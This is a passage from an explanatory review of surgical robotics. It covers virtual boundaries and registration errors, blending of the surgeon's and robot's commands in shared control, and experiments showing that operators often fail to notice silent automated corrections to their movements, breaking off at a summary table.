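In *Toward Improving Safety in Neurosurgery with an Active Handheld Instrument*, Moccia, Foti and colleagues (2018) used Micron to keep the instrument's tip away from blood vessels. A neural network identified the vessels in microscope images, other software reconstructed them in three dimensions, and the fixture was designed to keep the tip at least 2 mm away. The team tested it on clay vessels 2 to 4 mm thick, laid over photographs of brain operations, in 25 trials of 80 seconds each.

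The tip was inside the forbidden region 24% of the time, but the median intrusion was only 16.9 micrometres, less than a hundredth of the 2 mm margin. Such an intrusion would hardly matter beside a vessel of that size, at least while the vessel stayed where the software had placed it.

According to the review of eye-surgery robots, Micron's homepage describes the project as no longer active. Berger (2024) returned to Micron in a thesis at Carnegie Mellon, and lists resisting movement of the tip into unsafe areas among the tool's abilities.

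### Boundaries in bone, and what happens when they are misplaced

Bone suits virtual fixtures because it keeps its shape. Nia Kosari notes that a boundary made from a preoperative scan works well for a rigid structure such as the skull, while tissue that moves or deforms has to be modelled again in real time. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* describes fixtures in orthopaedic drilling as "virtual rails" that hold the tool to a planned path and resist when the surgeon strays from it. Moccia and colleagues mention the Navio, a handheld bone-sculpting tool for knee replacement that locates the bone during the operation without relying on images.

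All these systems depend on registration, and a registration error moves the whole boundary. Suppose the planned edge of a cut is 4 mm ahead and the surgeon again commands a 5 mm movement. The table shows the result for a robot that stops at its boundary and pushes back at 2 newtons per millimetre.

| Registration error | Boundary | Tip stops at | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 mm ahead | 4 mm | 2 N | Cut ends at the planned edge |
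| 2 mm toward the tool | 2 mm ahead | 2 mm | 6 N | Cut ends 2 mm too early |
| 2 mm away from the tool | 6 mm ahead | 5 mm | None | Cut goes 1 mm too far |

The last case is the most troubling because the robot makes no correction. The tip moves as the surgeon expects while it cuts bone that was supposed to stay. If the surgeon goes on to command 7 mm in total, the tip stops at 6 mm and the surgeon feels 2 newtons, the same force as in the first row, but the blade is now 2 mm past the planned edge.

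The spring law explains why the surgeon cannot feel the difference:

force = stiffness × (commanded position − planned edge − registration error)

Many combinations of position and registration error can make the surgeon feel the same force. The force indicates how far the command has gone past the software's boundary, but not whether that boundary is in the right place on the patient.

A navigation screen can miss the same error. If it uses the same registration to place the blade on a model of the bone, it will show the blade at the planned edge whenever the boundary stops it, even if the registration is wrong and the real blade is somewhere else. A warning tone triggered by the boundary would also sound at the wrong place. Extra signals that depend on the same registration make the stop more noticeable, but they don't confirm that it is in the right place.

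A person needs evidence from outside the loop to catch the error, such as a fresh X-ray or a direct view of the bone. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that experienced surgeons recognise and compensate for subtle misalignments when they operate by hand. Robots typically carry out the plan without any independent check that the registration is valid, so an error directly affects the position of the instrument or implant unless the system or a person detects it.

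### Can people check a registration by eye?

Much of the evidence comes from a group at Johns Hopkins that studies 2D/3D registration, which aligns flat X-ray images taken during an operation with a 3D scan. For a given alignment, a computer can calculate what an X-ray of the scan would look like. If the alignment is right, the calculated image should match the real X-ray, and a person can compare the two.

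In 2023, the group tested several ways of displaying this comparison for robotic spine surgery. Cho, Zou and colleagues report in their review that people could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable verification. A later study of the pelvis supported a similar conclusion.

The group then tried giving people a second opinion from a computer. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to accept or reject registrations of the pelvis, using images from five cadavers. A registration passed if it placed anatomical landmarks, on average, less than 2 mm from their true positions.

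Five people with engineering backgrounds judged 12 registrations in each of several conditions. They worked alone in one condition, saw the network's verdict in another, and in a third also saw an explanation, which consisted of a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the verdict and an indication of whether the network was certain. The test cases contained equal numbers of each kind of correct and incorrect verdict, so the researchers reweighted the scores to match how often each kind occurred in the full set.

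| Who judged | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the network's verdict | 71% |
| People with the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| Network alone | 76% |

People working alone did little better than chance. The network helped them, mostly because they followed it and it was usually right. When it was wrong, they struggled to override it. The explanations raised people's trust in the network without improving their overall judgement.

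Even the best figure in the table is less impressive than it looks, because about 72% of the registrations in the full set were bad. Someone who rejected every one without looking would have been right 72% of the time, which is more often than people were in any condition. That policy would still be useless in an operating room, where the team needs a registration it can use. The network's approvals were also weak evidence. Based on the frequencies that Cho, Do and colleagues give, about 45% of the registrations it accepted were off by 2 mm or more.

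With only five participants and 60 judgements in each condition, the gap between 71% and 68.1% could easily be due to chance. None of the participants was a surgeon. The researchers chose engineers because they might check such systems in future. Cho, Do and colleagues cite required accuracies in spine surgery from 0.0 to 3.8 mm, depending on the procedure, so the 2 mm shift in the bone-cutting example could be harmless at one site and dangerous at another.

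Laboratory results may also differ from what happens in an operation. Most studies of this kind take place at a desk, but Cho, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feeling the Stakes* that realistic surroundings change how participants respond and behave. With a patient in front of them, people might check more carefully, or they might have less time and attention for checking.

Software has not solved the problem either. Cho, Zou and colleagues describe an automated check from 2015 that failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the application it was designed for. They see more progress where both the image and the anatomy are three-dimensional. Augmented-reality displays, which overlay computer graphics on the surgeon's view, have helped people align virtual and real objects and locate landmarks on the skull.

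### Showing how uncertain the boundary is

An interface could show people how far to trust a registration instead of asking them to accept or reject it. The Johns Hopkins group has measured how well a registration's calculated uncertainty tracks its real error, because a confidence display is misleading if the two don't match. A registration can be accurate near the landmarks used to compute it and poor a few centimetres away, so a single score for the whole operating field may hide errors where accuracy matters. In work on brain tumours, Geshvadi and others (2025) developed ways to show how confidence varies across the field and tested them in virtual operations.

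For the bone cut, such a display might replace the sharp line 4 mm ahead with a band from 2 to 6 mm. The surgeon would then know that the blade may not be at the planned edge when it stops at 4 mm, and could pause to check when it enters the band at 2 mm. With a band that wide, the surgeon would also have to decide whether to stop early and leave bone behind or go on and risk cutting too much, a question the sharp line seemed to have settled.

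The software could make that decision itself. Frisken and others (2021) planned safer paths for instruments by combining uncertainty about the outlines of brain structures with predictions of how the brain would shift. Cho, Zou and colleagues go further and propose that the robot should automatically change how it moves when registration quality drops. In the example, the robot might bring its boundary forward from 4 mm to 2 mm when its confidence falls.

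This would protect a nerve behind the planned edge, but the boundary would then move during the operation. A surgeon who felt the saw stop at 4 mm on one pass would feel it stop at 2 mm on the next, for a reason unrelated to the bone or the plan. Unless the robot signals the change, the surgeon could easily mistake the early stop for a fault and push harder.

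## Mixing the surgeon's command with the robot's own

The boundaries and guides described so far block or shrink parts of the surgeon's movement. Under shared control, the robot also calculates its own movement, and the instrument carries out a combination of the surgeon's and the robot's. According to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed the first such systems in the early 1970s for work in space. The survey covers 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024. Researchers blended the operator's and robot's inputs directly in 32 of those papers and had software infer the operator's intent or goal in 22.

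### A weighted average of two movements

The simplest combination is a weighted average, known as linear blending:

executed motion = (1 − α) × human command + α × robot command

The blending weight α (alpha) is the robot's share. At 0 the surgeon has full control, and at 1 the surgeon's hand has no effect.

Suppose the surgeon moves a hand 15 mm to the right at 3:1 scaling. At the tip this is a command of (5, 0) mm, meaning 5 mm to the right and nothing upward. The robot's own calculation gives (4, 3) mm. If α is 0.4, the tip moves

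0.6 × (5, 0) + 0.4 × (4, 3) = (4.6, 1.2) mm

It travels about 4.8 mm, nearly as far as the surgeon expected, but in a direction about 15 degrees off. If the surgeon expected the tip to follow the hand, the correction is (−0.4, 1.2) mm, or about 1.3 mm in length. In general,

correction = α × (robot command − human command)

A small share of a very different command can therefore produce the same correction as a large share of a similar one. The tip makes the same movement in every row of this table. The last column gives the command the surgeon would need to move the tip 5 mm straight to the right if the robot repeated its own command.

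| Human command (mm) | Robot command (mm) | α | Tip moves (mm) | Command needed to go straight (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.4 | (4.6, 1.2) | (5.7, −2) |
| (5, 0) | (4.5, 1.5) | 0.8 | (4.6, 1.2) | (7, −6) |
| (5, 0) | (3, 6) | 0.2 | (4.6, 1.2) | (5.5, −1.5) |
| (4.6, 1.2) | any | 0 | (4.6, 1.2) | (5, 0) |

A surgeon watching the tip cannot tell these cases apart. Even perfect knowledge of their own hand movement would not help them distinguish the first three. Yet to hold a straight line, the surgeon has to aim 1.5 mm low in one case and 6 mm low in another. In the last row, the surgeon's hand drifted upward and the robot did not contribute, but few people know their own movements well enough to rule that out.

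### Inferring the surgeon's goal

The robot's command sometimes comes from a plan made before the operation. Otherwise, software has to work out where the surgeon is heading. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, worked out the operator's target for a general-purpose robot by combining the operator's gaze with the tool's path. People usually look at an object before they reach it, so gaze gives the earlier clue, but eyes wander. The tool's path can also mislead, because it can pass close to objects the operator isn't aiming for.

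The software gives each possible target a probability based on gaze and another based on the path so far, multiplies the two, and picks the target with the highest product. Suppose a needle could be heading for mark A or mark B. Based on gaze, the probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Based on the path, they are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The products are 0.28 for A and 0.18 for B, which makes the probability of A about 61% of the total, so the software picks A and the robot's command points toward it.

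The next step is to decide how much that command should count. Li and colleagues calculate a confidence in the inferred goal that grows as the tool approaches it:

confidence = erf((1 − d/D) / a)

Here d is the distance to the inferred goal, D is the distance at which assistance begins, and a depends on how far the software's past inferences were from the true targets. The error function, erf, rises from 0 and levels off at 1. For example, if D is 40 mm and a is 1, confidence is 0.28 at 30 mm from the goal, 0.52 at 20 mm and 0.71 at 10 mm. If a designer sets α equal to this confidence, the robot's share more than doubles between 30 mm and 10 mm from the goal.

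Researchers disagree about whether the robot should take more control as it nears the target. Many give it more because the operator's intended target is clearer by then. Others give it less because errors in locating the target or positioning the arm are most likely to cause a failure at that stage. Li and colleagues argue that each approach accounts for one kind of uncertainty and neglects the other, and their rule combines the two. For a surgeon, this means that one robot might take over in the final few millimetres while another hands control back.

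### How blending can go wrong unnoticed

If the software picks the wrong goal, the error is hardest to notice at the start of the movement. When one target is 40 mm straight ahead and another is 10 mm to its side, their directions differ by only 14 degrees, so a pull toward the wrong one changes the tool's direction only slightly. When the first target is 10 mm away, the difference is 45 degrees, and by then α may be much higher. A wrong inference can also reinforce itself. Li and colleagues infer the goal partly from the path of the robot's tool, which includes the robot's own contribution once blending begins. A pull toward the wrong target brings the tool closer to it, which makes that target look more likely.

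A change in α can surprise the surgeon even when the goal is right. With the same two commands as before, the tip moves 3.5 degrees off the surgeon's line when α is 0.1 and 30 degrees off when α is 0.8, so practice at one value prepares a surgeon poorly for the other.

Finally, the robot may pursue the right goal by a route the surgeon doesn't expect. Suppose a blood vessel lies straight ahead. The surgeon steers around one side with a command of (4, 3), while the robot plans to pass on the other side with (4, −3). Either route is safe, but at an α of 0.5 the tip moves (4, 0), straight at the vessel. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of non-surgical robots, notes more generally that mixing a person's input with an automatic policy does not guarantee the kind of movement either was meant to produce.

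### An experiment with different ways of setting α

*Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of choosing α. Eight people used two hand controls to position two magnets, which pulled a 4 mm capsule-like robot through a printed model of branching blood vessels. A path planner supplied the robot's commands. In the adaptive condition, a neural network used microscope video, the distance to the vessel walls and the operator's grip force to set α separately for each hand. The table gives averages over three routes.

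| Robot's share | Time (s) | Path (cm) | Wall contacts | Workload (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 6.73 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 21.6 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 5.81 |
| 0.7, then 0 within 5 mm of the goal | 19.4 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 5.04 |
| Set by the network, 0 to 0.9 | 13.7 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 3.23 |

The adaptive weight was clearly best. The fixed weight made the average path less smooth and slightly longer than it was with no help, as one would expect if the two commands often pointed in different directions. The hard switch from 0.7 to 0 produced the jerkiest movement.

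The comparison does not prove that continuous adjustment caused the gain, because each rival method had only one setting. The network was also trained on video of the same vessel model, in which three researchers had labelled 5,000 frames with the α they thought appropriate. Its choice of α might be worse in an unfamiliar vessel. The study had eight participants, which is close to normal for this field. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten among studies with more than two participants, and 41 of the 195 papers they reviewed had fewer than two.

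Wang and colleagues capped α at 0.9 so that the operator always keeps at least 10% of the control. But at 0.9, an operator who wants to hold the magnet still against a robot command of 1 mm has to pull 9 mm the other way. The operator can also squeeze the handle, because the network treats a firm grip as a sign that the operator wants control back.

The hand controls also push the operator toward the planned path, but the software multiplies this force by (1 − α), so it fades as the robot's share grows. Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015), in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, instead scaled force feedback by the level of autonomy to show someone fitting a peg into a hole how confident the machine was. Wang and colleagues measured speed, contacts, smoothness and workload, but not whether people knew how much control they had at a given moment.

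### Confidence-based control on the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched pig bowel in the animal experiments mentioned earlier. In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), Saeidi and colleagues used it to cut flat patterns in pig fat with an electric cutting tool while blood hid part of the pattern. They first measured how accurately a person and the robot each followed the pattern alone. From these results they built a confidence model for each and a rule that turned the two confidences into shares of control.

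Sharing control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% over manual control and reduced the operator's working time to 44%, so the saving in effort was much more impressive than the gain in accuracy. This kind of confidence concerns how well the person and the robot can each do the job, rather than which goal the person has in mind. It may also be easier for a surgeon to follow, because if blood on the pattern lowers the robot's share of control, the surgeon can see the blood.

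*Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning* (Kam, 2023) describes a 2021 method for STAR that predicted whether the robot would place a stitch successfully and suggested manual assistance when necessary, instead of continuously mixing the surgeon's commands with the robot's. The robot was closing the vaginal cuff, the end of the vagina that a surgeon sews shut after removing the uterus. On synthetic tissue, the method's predictions were 94.74% accurate. The robot placed 85.4% of stitches correctly on its own and 98.1% with human help on about a quarter of them.

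A request for help also signals that control is about to change hands, so it avoids the problem of an unannounced correction, but each request is an interruption. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* reports that researchers also helped STAR in its later work on pig bowel, intervening in about 40% of trials, for example by holding the thread.

### Sharing the movements of a stitch

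A curved needle does least damage when it follows its own curve through the tissue, which requires the surgeon to move and twist the hand at the same time. Fontanelli, Yang and Siciliano (2018), in *A comparison of assistive methods for suturing in MIRS*, divided this work between surgeon and robot on a da Vinci Research Kit. The user touched the tissue where the needle should enter and leave, and the software drew a circular arc between the two points. Ten engineers and surgeons then stitched artificial tissue in four ways:

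- Manual: the user controlled the needle completely.
- Supervised: the robot drove the needle along the arc, and the user started and stopped it.
- Position: the user moved the needle while springs in the hand control guided the hand along the arc, and the robot turned the needle automatically.
- Rotation: the user twisted the grip, and the robot converted the twist into progress along the arc.

Manual stitching took about twice as long as the assisted methods and put about twice as much sideways force on the tissue. The supervised robot was the most precise, but it succeeded less than 75% of the time, mainly because the needle was poorly positioned in the gripper or the user had marked the stitch poorly. The two shared methods succeeded more often because users could correct the path during the stitch. Fewer users reported a loss of control with the shared methods than with the supervised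 one. Six in ten users preferred the rotation method.

Dividing a movement in this way amounts to giving each direction its own fixed α. In the position method, α is 0 for the needle's position and 1 for its orientation. A surgeon can learn that twisting the wrist has no effect, just as they would learn a scaling ratio. Users could also read on the display which method was active.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, let the division change with each stage of the stitch. A neural network watched the movements of the hands and instruments and classified them as positioning, pushing, pulling, handing off the needle or "other". Each stage had its own robot target. During a push, for instance, the robot resisted only movement along the wound. The software then combined two targets:

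target = λ × robot's target + (1 − λ) × predicted human target

The symbol λ (lambda) has the same role as α. The human term is a prediction calculated from the force on the hand control, so even when λ is 0, the instrument moves toward where the software expects the hand to go.

Seven novices, a medical student and a neurosurgeon, none of whom had used a surgical robot before, each made four stitches with and without this help. The novices' average time fell from 892 to 653 seconds, and the neurosurgeon's from 1,162 to 874. The novices' average error in the needle's angle also fell, from 29 degrees to 7. The help included a pedal that aligned the needle automatically, which may account for much of that improvement. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by using a flat screen and a 50-millisecond delay, so the help might save less time on a hospital console.

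The network identified the stage correctly 65 to 67% of the time during live stitching, compared with 81% on recordings of the expert who had supplied its training data. Some mistakes would have been harmless, because a movement classed as "other" gets no assistance. λ could not be used to detect the rest, because it measured how reliably the camera had recently found tracking markers on the instrument and the artificial tissue. Eight sightings and two misses, weighted equally, would give a λ of about 0.8 whether or not the network had identified the right stage. A separate filter accepted a stage only when the network's probability for it was above 0.8, but about a third of classifications were still wrong. A confidence value can therefore be high when the goal is wrong, if the two are based on different evidence.

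### A drill that slows when the surgeon looks away

Most designs give the robot more control when it is surer of itself. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, made the robot's share depend on the surgeon's attention instead. Pedicle screws hold vertebrae together, and each needs a pilot hole through a narrow bridge of bone. The surgeon wears an augmented-reality headset that displays an enlarged model of the vertebra and tracks the eyes. Software calculates the fraction of the last two seconds in which the eyes rested on the vertebra, the drill or the planned hole, and turns it into a weight w:

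- Below 0.1, w is 0 and the surgeon drills by hand.
- Between 0.1 and 0.9, w = (attention − 0.1) / 0.8.
- Above 0.9, w is 1 and the robot drills at 1 mm a second.

The robot restrains sideways movement at every setting. The weight sets the stiffness of a virtual spring that draws the hand control, and with it the drill, down the planned path. It does not average the surgeon's movement with the robot's. At full autonomy, the surgeon's hand moves passively with the drill.

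Three people drilled 30 mm holes in synthetic bone under full robot control, full manual control and the gaze-based scheme, without being told which was active. Partway through, they spent 20 seconds doing mental arithmetic shown on another screen. A fully automatic drill could advance 20 mm in that time with nobody watching. The gaze-based scheme allowed the least drill movement during the distraction and required the least pushing over the whole task.

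With three participants, the study is more a demonstration than a test. The distraction also suited the method because it drew participants' eyes to another screen. Someone who stares at the drill while thinking about something else would keep the robot at full autonomy.

The scheme can also change how hard the drill pushes when nothing in the bone has changed. If a surgeon glances at a colleague for one second, attention falls to 0.5 and w falls from 1 to 0.5, before smoothing, so the drill pushes less hard. The bone also feels different, because the software multiplies the measured drilling force by (1 − 0.5w) before passing it to the surgeon's hand. A resistance of 4 newtons feels like 2 under full autonomy and 4 under manual control, so a surgeon could mistake the change for denser bone.

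Outside surgery, *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) proposes adjusting control to the operator's changing mental state while keeping the robot within mathematically guaranteed safety limits.

### Learned policies since 2025

In the systems above, engineers specified the robot's target or path. A learned policy is a program that learns its movements by trial and error or from examples, so there may be no planned path to show the surgeon.

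Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, trained policies to work with an operator in steering a simulated instrument around an obstacle, without prescribing a route. The software adds the operator's force to the robot's instead of averaging them. If the operator pushes left with 0.03 newtons and the robot pushes right equally hard, the instrument stays still, and the operator would not be able to tell from the picture alone that the robot was pushing back.

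A real surgeon cannot sit through the many repetitions needed to train a policy like this, so the researchers tried two substitutes. One was a simple formula that pulls toward the planned path like a damped spring, and the other was a second learned policy that adapted along with the robot's. Two real operators then worked with the finished policies. The policies trained with the formula succeeded in every recorded trial, and they were faster and opposed the operators' commands less than the policies trained with a learned substitute.

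This result is unfavorable to the more sophisticated method. One plausible explanation is that two policies trained together learn behavior that works with each other but not with a person. The test had only two operators, and the team had also used their movements to tune the link between hand control and simulation, so the result points to a possible problem but doesn't establish a general one.

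Varga, Fritz and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation*, used simple guiding forces instead of a learned policy. Users had to steer a simulated da Vinci instrument along a wire without touching it. A force that grew in proportion to the error significantly reduced contacts and time, but a more elaborate force that stiffened progressively did not.

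Large pretrained models are also used in shared control, though not yet in surgery. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with those of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Such a model can be used for many more goals than a planner built for one task, so the operator has more possibilities to consider when the robot does something unexpected.

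Other learned policies help a surgeon by moving a separate instrument. They don't correct the surgeon's commands, so the surgeon's own instruments still follow the surgeon's hands. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested policies for suture following, an assistant's job, on silicone models. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), Colan, Davila and colleagues describe a simulation in which people and learned policies controlled different instruments. The teams succeeded every time, with fewer collisions when people controlled the grippers and the policy controlled the cutting tool.

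### What has reached patients

None of these blending systems has reached patients. Their developers tested them in simulation, on artificial tissue or on animal fat. Chen and colleagues leave clinical trials of their drill to future work. Robotic assistants with their own instruments are at a similar stage. Of the 32 studies that Colan and colleagues reviewed, 62% used physical models, 19% used simulation and 19% used tissue outside the body.

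The closest systems used in hospitals follow a fixed plan and do not infer what the surgeon is trying to do. For example, the TMINI knee tool compensates for the surgeon's hand movement, and the drill of the ORTHBOT spinal robot places guide wires by itself while the surgeon monitors the drilling force. Chen and colleagues cite a randomised trial of ORTHBOT at several hospitals, published in 2021.

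Varga and colleagues point out that outside researchers cannot change the da Vinci 5's control software, which is one obstacle to progress. These researchers instead work on the da Vinci Research Kit, which more than 40 institutions have built from retired first-generation machines.

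## Why operators miss changes to their own movements

In the main blending example, the surgeon pushed straight to the right and the tip travelled about 15 degrees off that line. Experiments suggest that people often do not notice a change like this, at least when it helps them, even though they know where they meant to go. Nearly all of these experiments used volunteers with keyboards, mice or joysticks, so they are better evidence about people in general than about surgeons.

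Most studies of why operators miss changes to their own movements measure the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes this as the feeling of being at the origin of one's actions and of controlling their consequences. An operator who feels fully in control has little reason to suspect that the robot has corrected a movement.

The simplest way to measure this feeling is to ask people to rate it. A less direct way is to measure how much they underestimate the time between deliberately pressing a key and hearing the sound it causes. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and take a weaker effect as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

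### Comparing a movement with a prediction

According to the comparator account, the brain uses each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the person will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, the person feels that they caused the movement. A small mismatch weakens this feeling, and a large enough one removes it.

The mismatch between the tip's predicted and actual positions equals the correction, which is about 1.3 mm in the blending example. Whether the surgeon notices it depends on how precisely they can predict the tip's position. If they can predict it only to within 2 mm, a 1.3 mm mismatch looks like ordinary inaccuracy.

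There is good evidence that people make such comparisons. They feel more agency over movements they choose than over movements someone else imposes, and they feel less agency when the result of a movement arrives late. Researchers have also used the account to explain why some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements.

Yet people can also feel that they control movements they did not make. *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Nielsen asked people to draw a straight line to a goal. After a few repetitions, he secretly inserted a mirror so that they saw another person's hand instead of their own, and they took it for theirs. In a later experiment by Daniel Wegner and others, participants stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them placed and moved the helper's own arms where the participants'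 arms would have been. Participants who heard each instruction in advance reported some control over the helper's arms.

Wegner proposes that people infer afterwards whether they caused something. They conclude that they did if they intended the action beforehand, the action fits the intention, and nothing else seems a likelier cause. A small, helpful correction by a surgical robot meets all three conditions, because the surgeon meant to reach the vessel, the tip reached it, and nobody else was holding the controls.

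### Judging control by success

People also use the outcome of a task to judge who was in control, and those who do well tend to conclude that they were. Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene found this in a computer game in which players moved a box to catch falling letters. Players rated their control higher when their scores were higher, even when they knew that something else had raised the scores. In one condition, for instance, the game counted a catch when the box only came near the letter.

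How do people combine this clue with the comparison between predicted and actual movement? James Moore and Paul Fletcher proposed that people give more weight to whichever clue is more reliable at the time. A simplified version looks like this:

sense of control = w × match + (1 − w) × success

"Match" is how well the movement fits the prediction, "success" is how well the task goes, and w is the weight given to the match. All three range from 0 to 1. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

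| | Match | Success | Control if w = 0.8 | Control if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Silent help | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Silent help changes the movement but improves the result. It makes operators feel less in control when they can predict the movement well (w = 0.8), but more in control when prediction is difficult (w = 0.3).

### A computer that discarded wrong key presses

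Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested the two clues against each other. Seventeen students had to steer a moving dot into a small square in a corner of the screen as quickly as possible. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, and holding the key down turned it faster. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and this delay stayed the same throughout each trial.

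In half of the 60 trials, the computer helped by discarding some of the students' presses. If the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the computer ignored any press that would have turned it further away. It carried out every other press normally. After each trial, the students rated how much control they had over the dot, from 1 to 9. The researchers did not tell them about the help, but warned them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control.

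| Delay | Presses discarded in helped trials | Effect of help on time taken | Effect of help on rated control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant change (p = 0.25) | No change (p = 0.997) |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster (p < 0.01) | Higher (p < 0.01) |

On average, the computer took away about 42% of the students' control, and overall this made them feel more in control. Only one student noticed that the dot failed to respond to many commands when it was heading straight for the target.

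The students still compared their movements with their predictions to some extent. With help, they did at least as well at a delay of 400 milliseconds as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they rated their control lower (p < 0.05) because the delay itself bothered them.

Wen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which help could raise ratings directly or by improving performance. The direct effect was zero and the effect through performance was positive. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they measured performance and ratings without controlling either. The model's perfect fit adds little support, because a model that includes every possible effect, as this one does, would fit almost any data.

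The first row of the table, for the 100-millisecond delay, matters most for surgery, because a robot in the same room as the surgeon should respond quickly and both longer delays exceed the 320 milliseconds that one team considered the practical limit for telesurgery. At 100 milliseconds, silent help did not make anyone feel more in control, probably because the students steered well enough without it and so had no extra success to take credit for.

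That is only partly reassuring, because the students did not feel less in control either, even though the computer discarded nearly a third of their presses. Their ratings should have dropped if they had been comparing each press with its result. The experiment had 17 participants, so it could have missed a small drop, and the warning about delays and loss of control may have led the students to excuse presses that did nothing. Still, a fast response did not noticeably help them sense the interference.

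### How much help people can receive and still feel in control

Wen and colleagues tested only one kind of help, either on or off. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount. Sixty people, thirty in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a wide bar that moved unpredictably and changed its width. The computer shrank the cursor's distance from the centre by a set percentage:

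visible error = (1 − automation level) × operator's error

This is linear blending, with the automation level as α and the centre of the bar as the robot's command. If the operator's joystick alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, 90% automation moved it 90 pixels closer, so it appeared 10 pixels away. The operators never saw where their own movement would have put the cursor, and nobody told them about the help.

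At 33% automation, people rated their feeling of control significantly higher than they did under manual control. At 66, 80, 85 and 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those for manual control. The ratings fell below those for manual control only at 95% (p = 0.04) and at full automation, where the joystick had no effect on the cursor.

In some trials, the computer increased the error by a third or by two thirds. With the smaller increase, people rated their own performance significantly lower, but their ratings of control did not fall significantly (p = 0.08). Some of them may have blamed themselves for errors that the computer had added. A surgeon working with a badly registered guide could make the same mistake.

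Ueda and colleagues concluded that leaving operators a small contribution to the movement may be enough to preserve their sense of agency. They see this as a way to keep people engaged with automated equipment. The same result is a problem if operators need to notice corrections, because at 90% automation the operator contributes a tenth of the movement and feels about as much in control as when contributing all of it. If the automation then stopped without warning, the same hand movement would miss by 100 pixels instead of 10.

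The 90% figure is specific to this task. The bar's centre had no mark and its edges kept shifting, so people could not easily tell how well they were tracking it. The cursor was also invisible for the first five seconds, to hide any odd movement at the start. A surgeon who can see both the instrument and its target clearly might notice the interference at a much lower level.

An experiment by David Coyle and others found a much earlier loss of the feeling of responsibility. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes how people clicked on targets with a mouse while a computer gave them varying amounts of help with aiming. Each click produced a tone after a short interval, and people estimated the length of the interval. With mild help, they still underestimated it, which suggests that they felt responsible for the click. With medium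 or high help, this underestimation shrank significantly, even though the computer was moving the pointer where they wanted it to go.

The two experiments are hard to compare because Coyle's participants knew that the help varied and Ueda's did not. Coyle's measure also concerned the click and its tone rather than the pointer's path, so it could have missed changes in how people felt about the path. A related joystick experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan suggests that success also matters. More help weakened intentional binding when people missed the target, but not when they hit it.

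### A robot arm that people felt less in control of

The study closest to a real robot had the opposite result to Wen's. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to a can of tomato paste with a joystick. The arm was a type that helps people with everyday tasks, not a surgical one. Software blended each person's command with a straight line to the can, with the software's share (α) set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The blend changed only the direction of movement. The joystick still set the speed, so even at an α of 1 the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick.

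As α rose, people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm," and the robot's path got shorter. Across 120 trials, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (r = 0.52). This correlation is less precise than it looks because each person contributed five trials, and it partly reflects α's effect on both measures.

The same people also compared pairs of trials and judged which one gave the robot more control, or whether they were equal. When α differed by 0.1, most people called the trials equal. When it differed by 0.2 or more, more people answered correctly than incorrectly. In the surgical example, raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase the angle between the tip's path and the surgeon's line from 15 to 22 degrees.

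A surgeon might not notice that change. Collier and colleagues explained blending to their participants with a diagram, let them practise with a dial that set α, and then asked them to look for a difference. The participants still got only three rounds in five right on average.

| Study | What the help did | Did people know about it? | Effect of help on the sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
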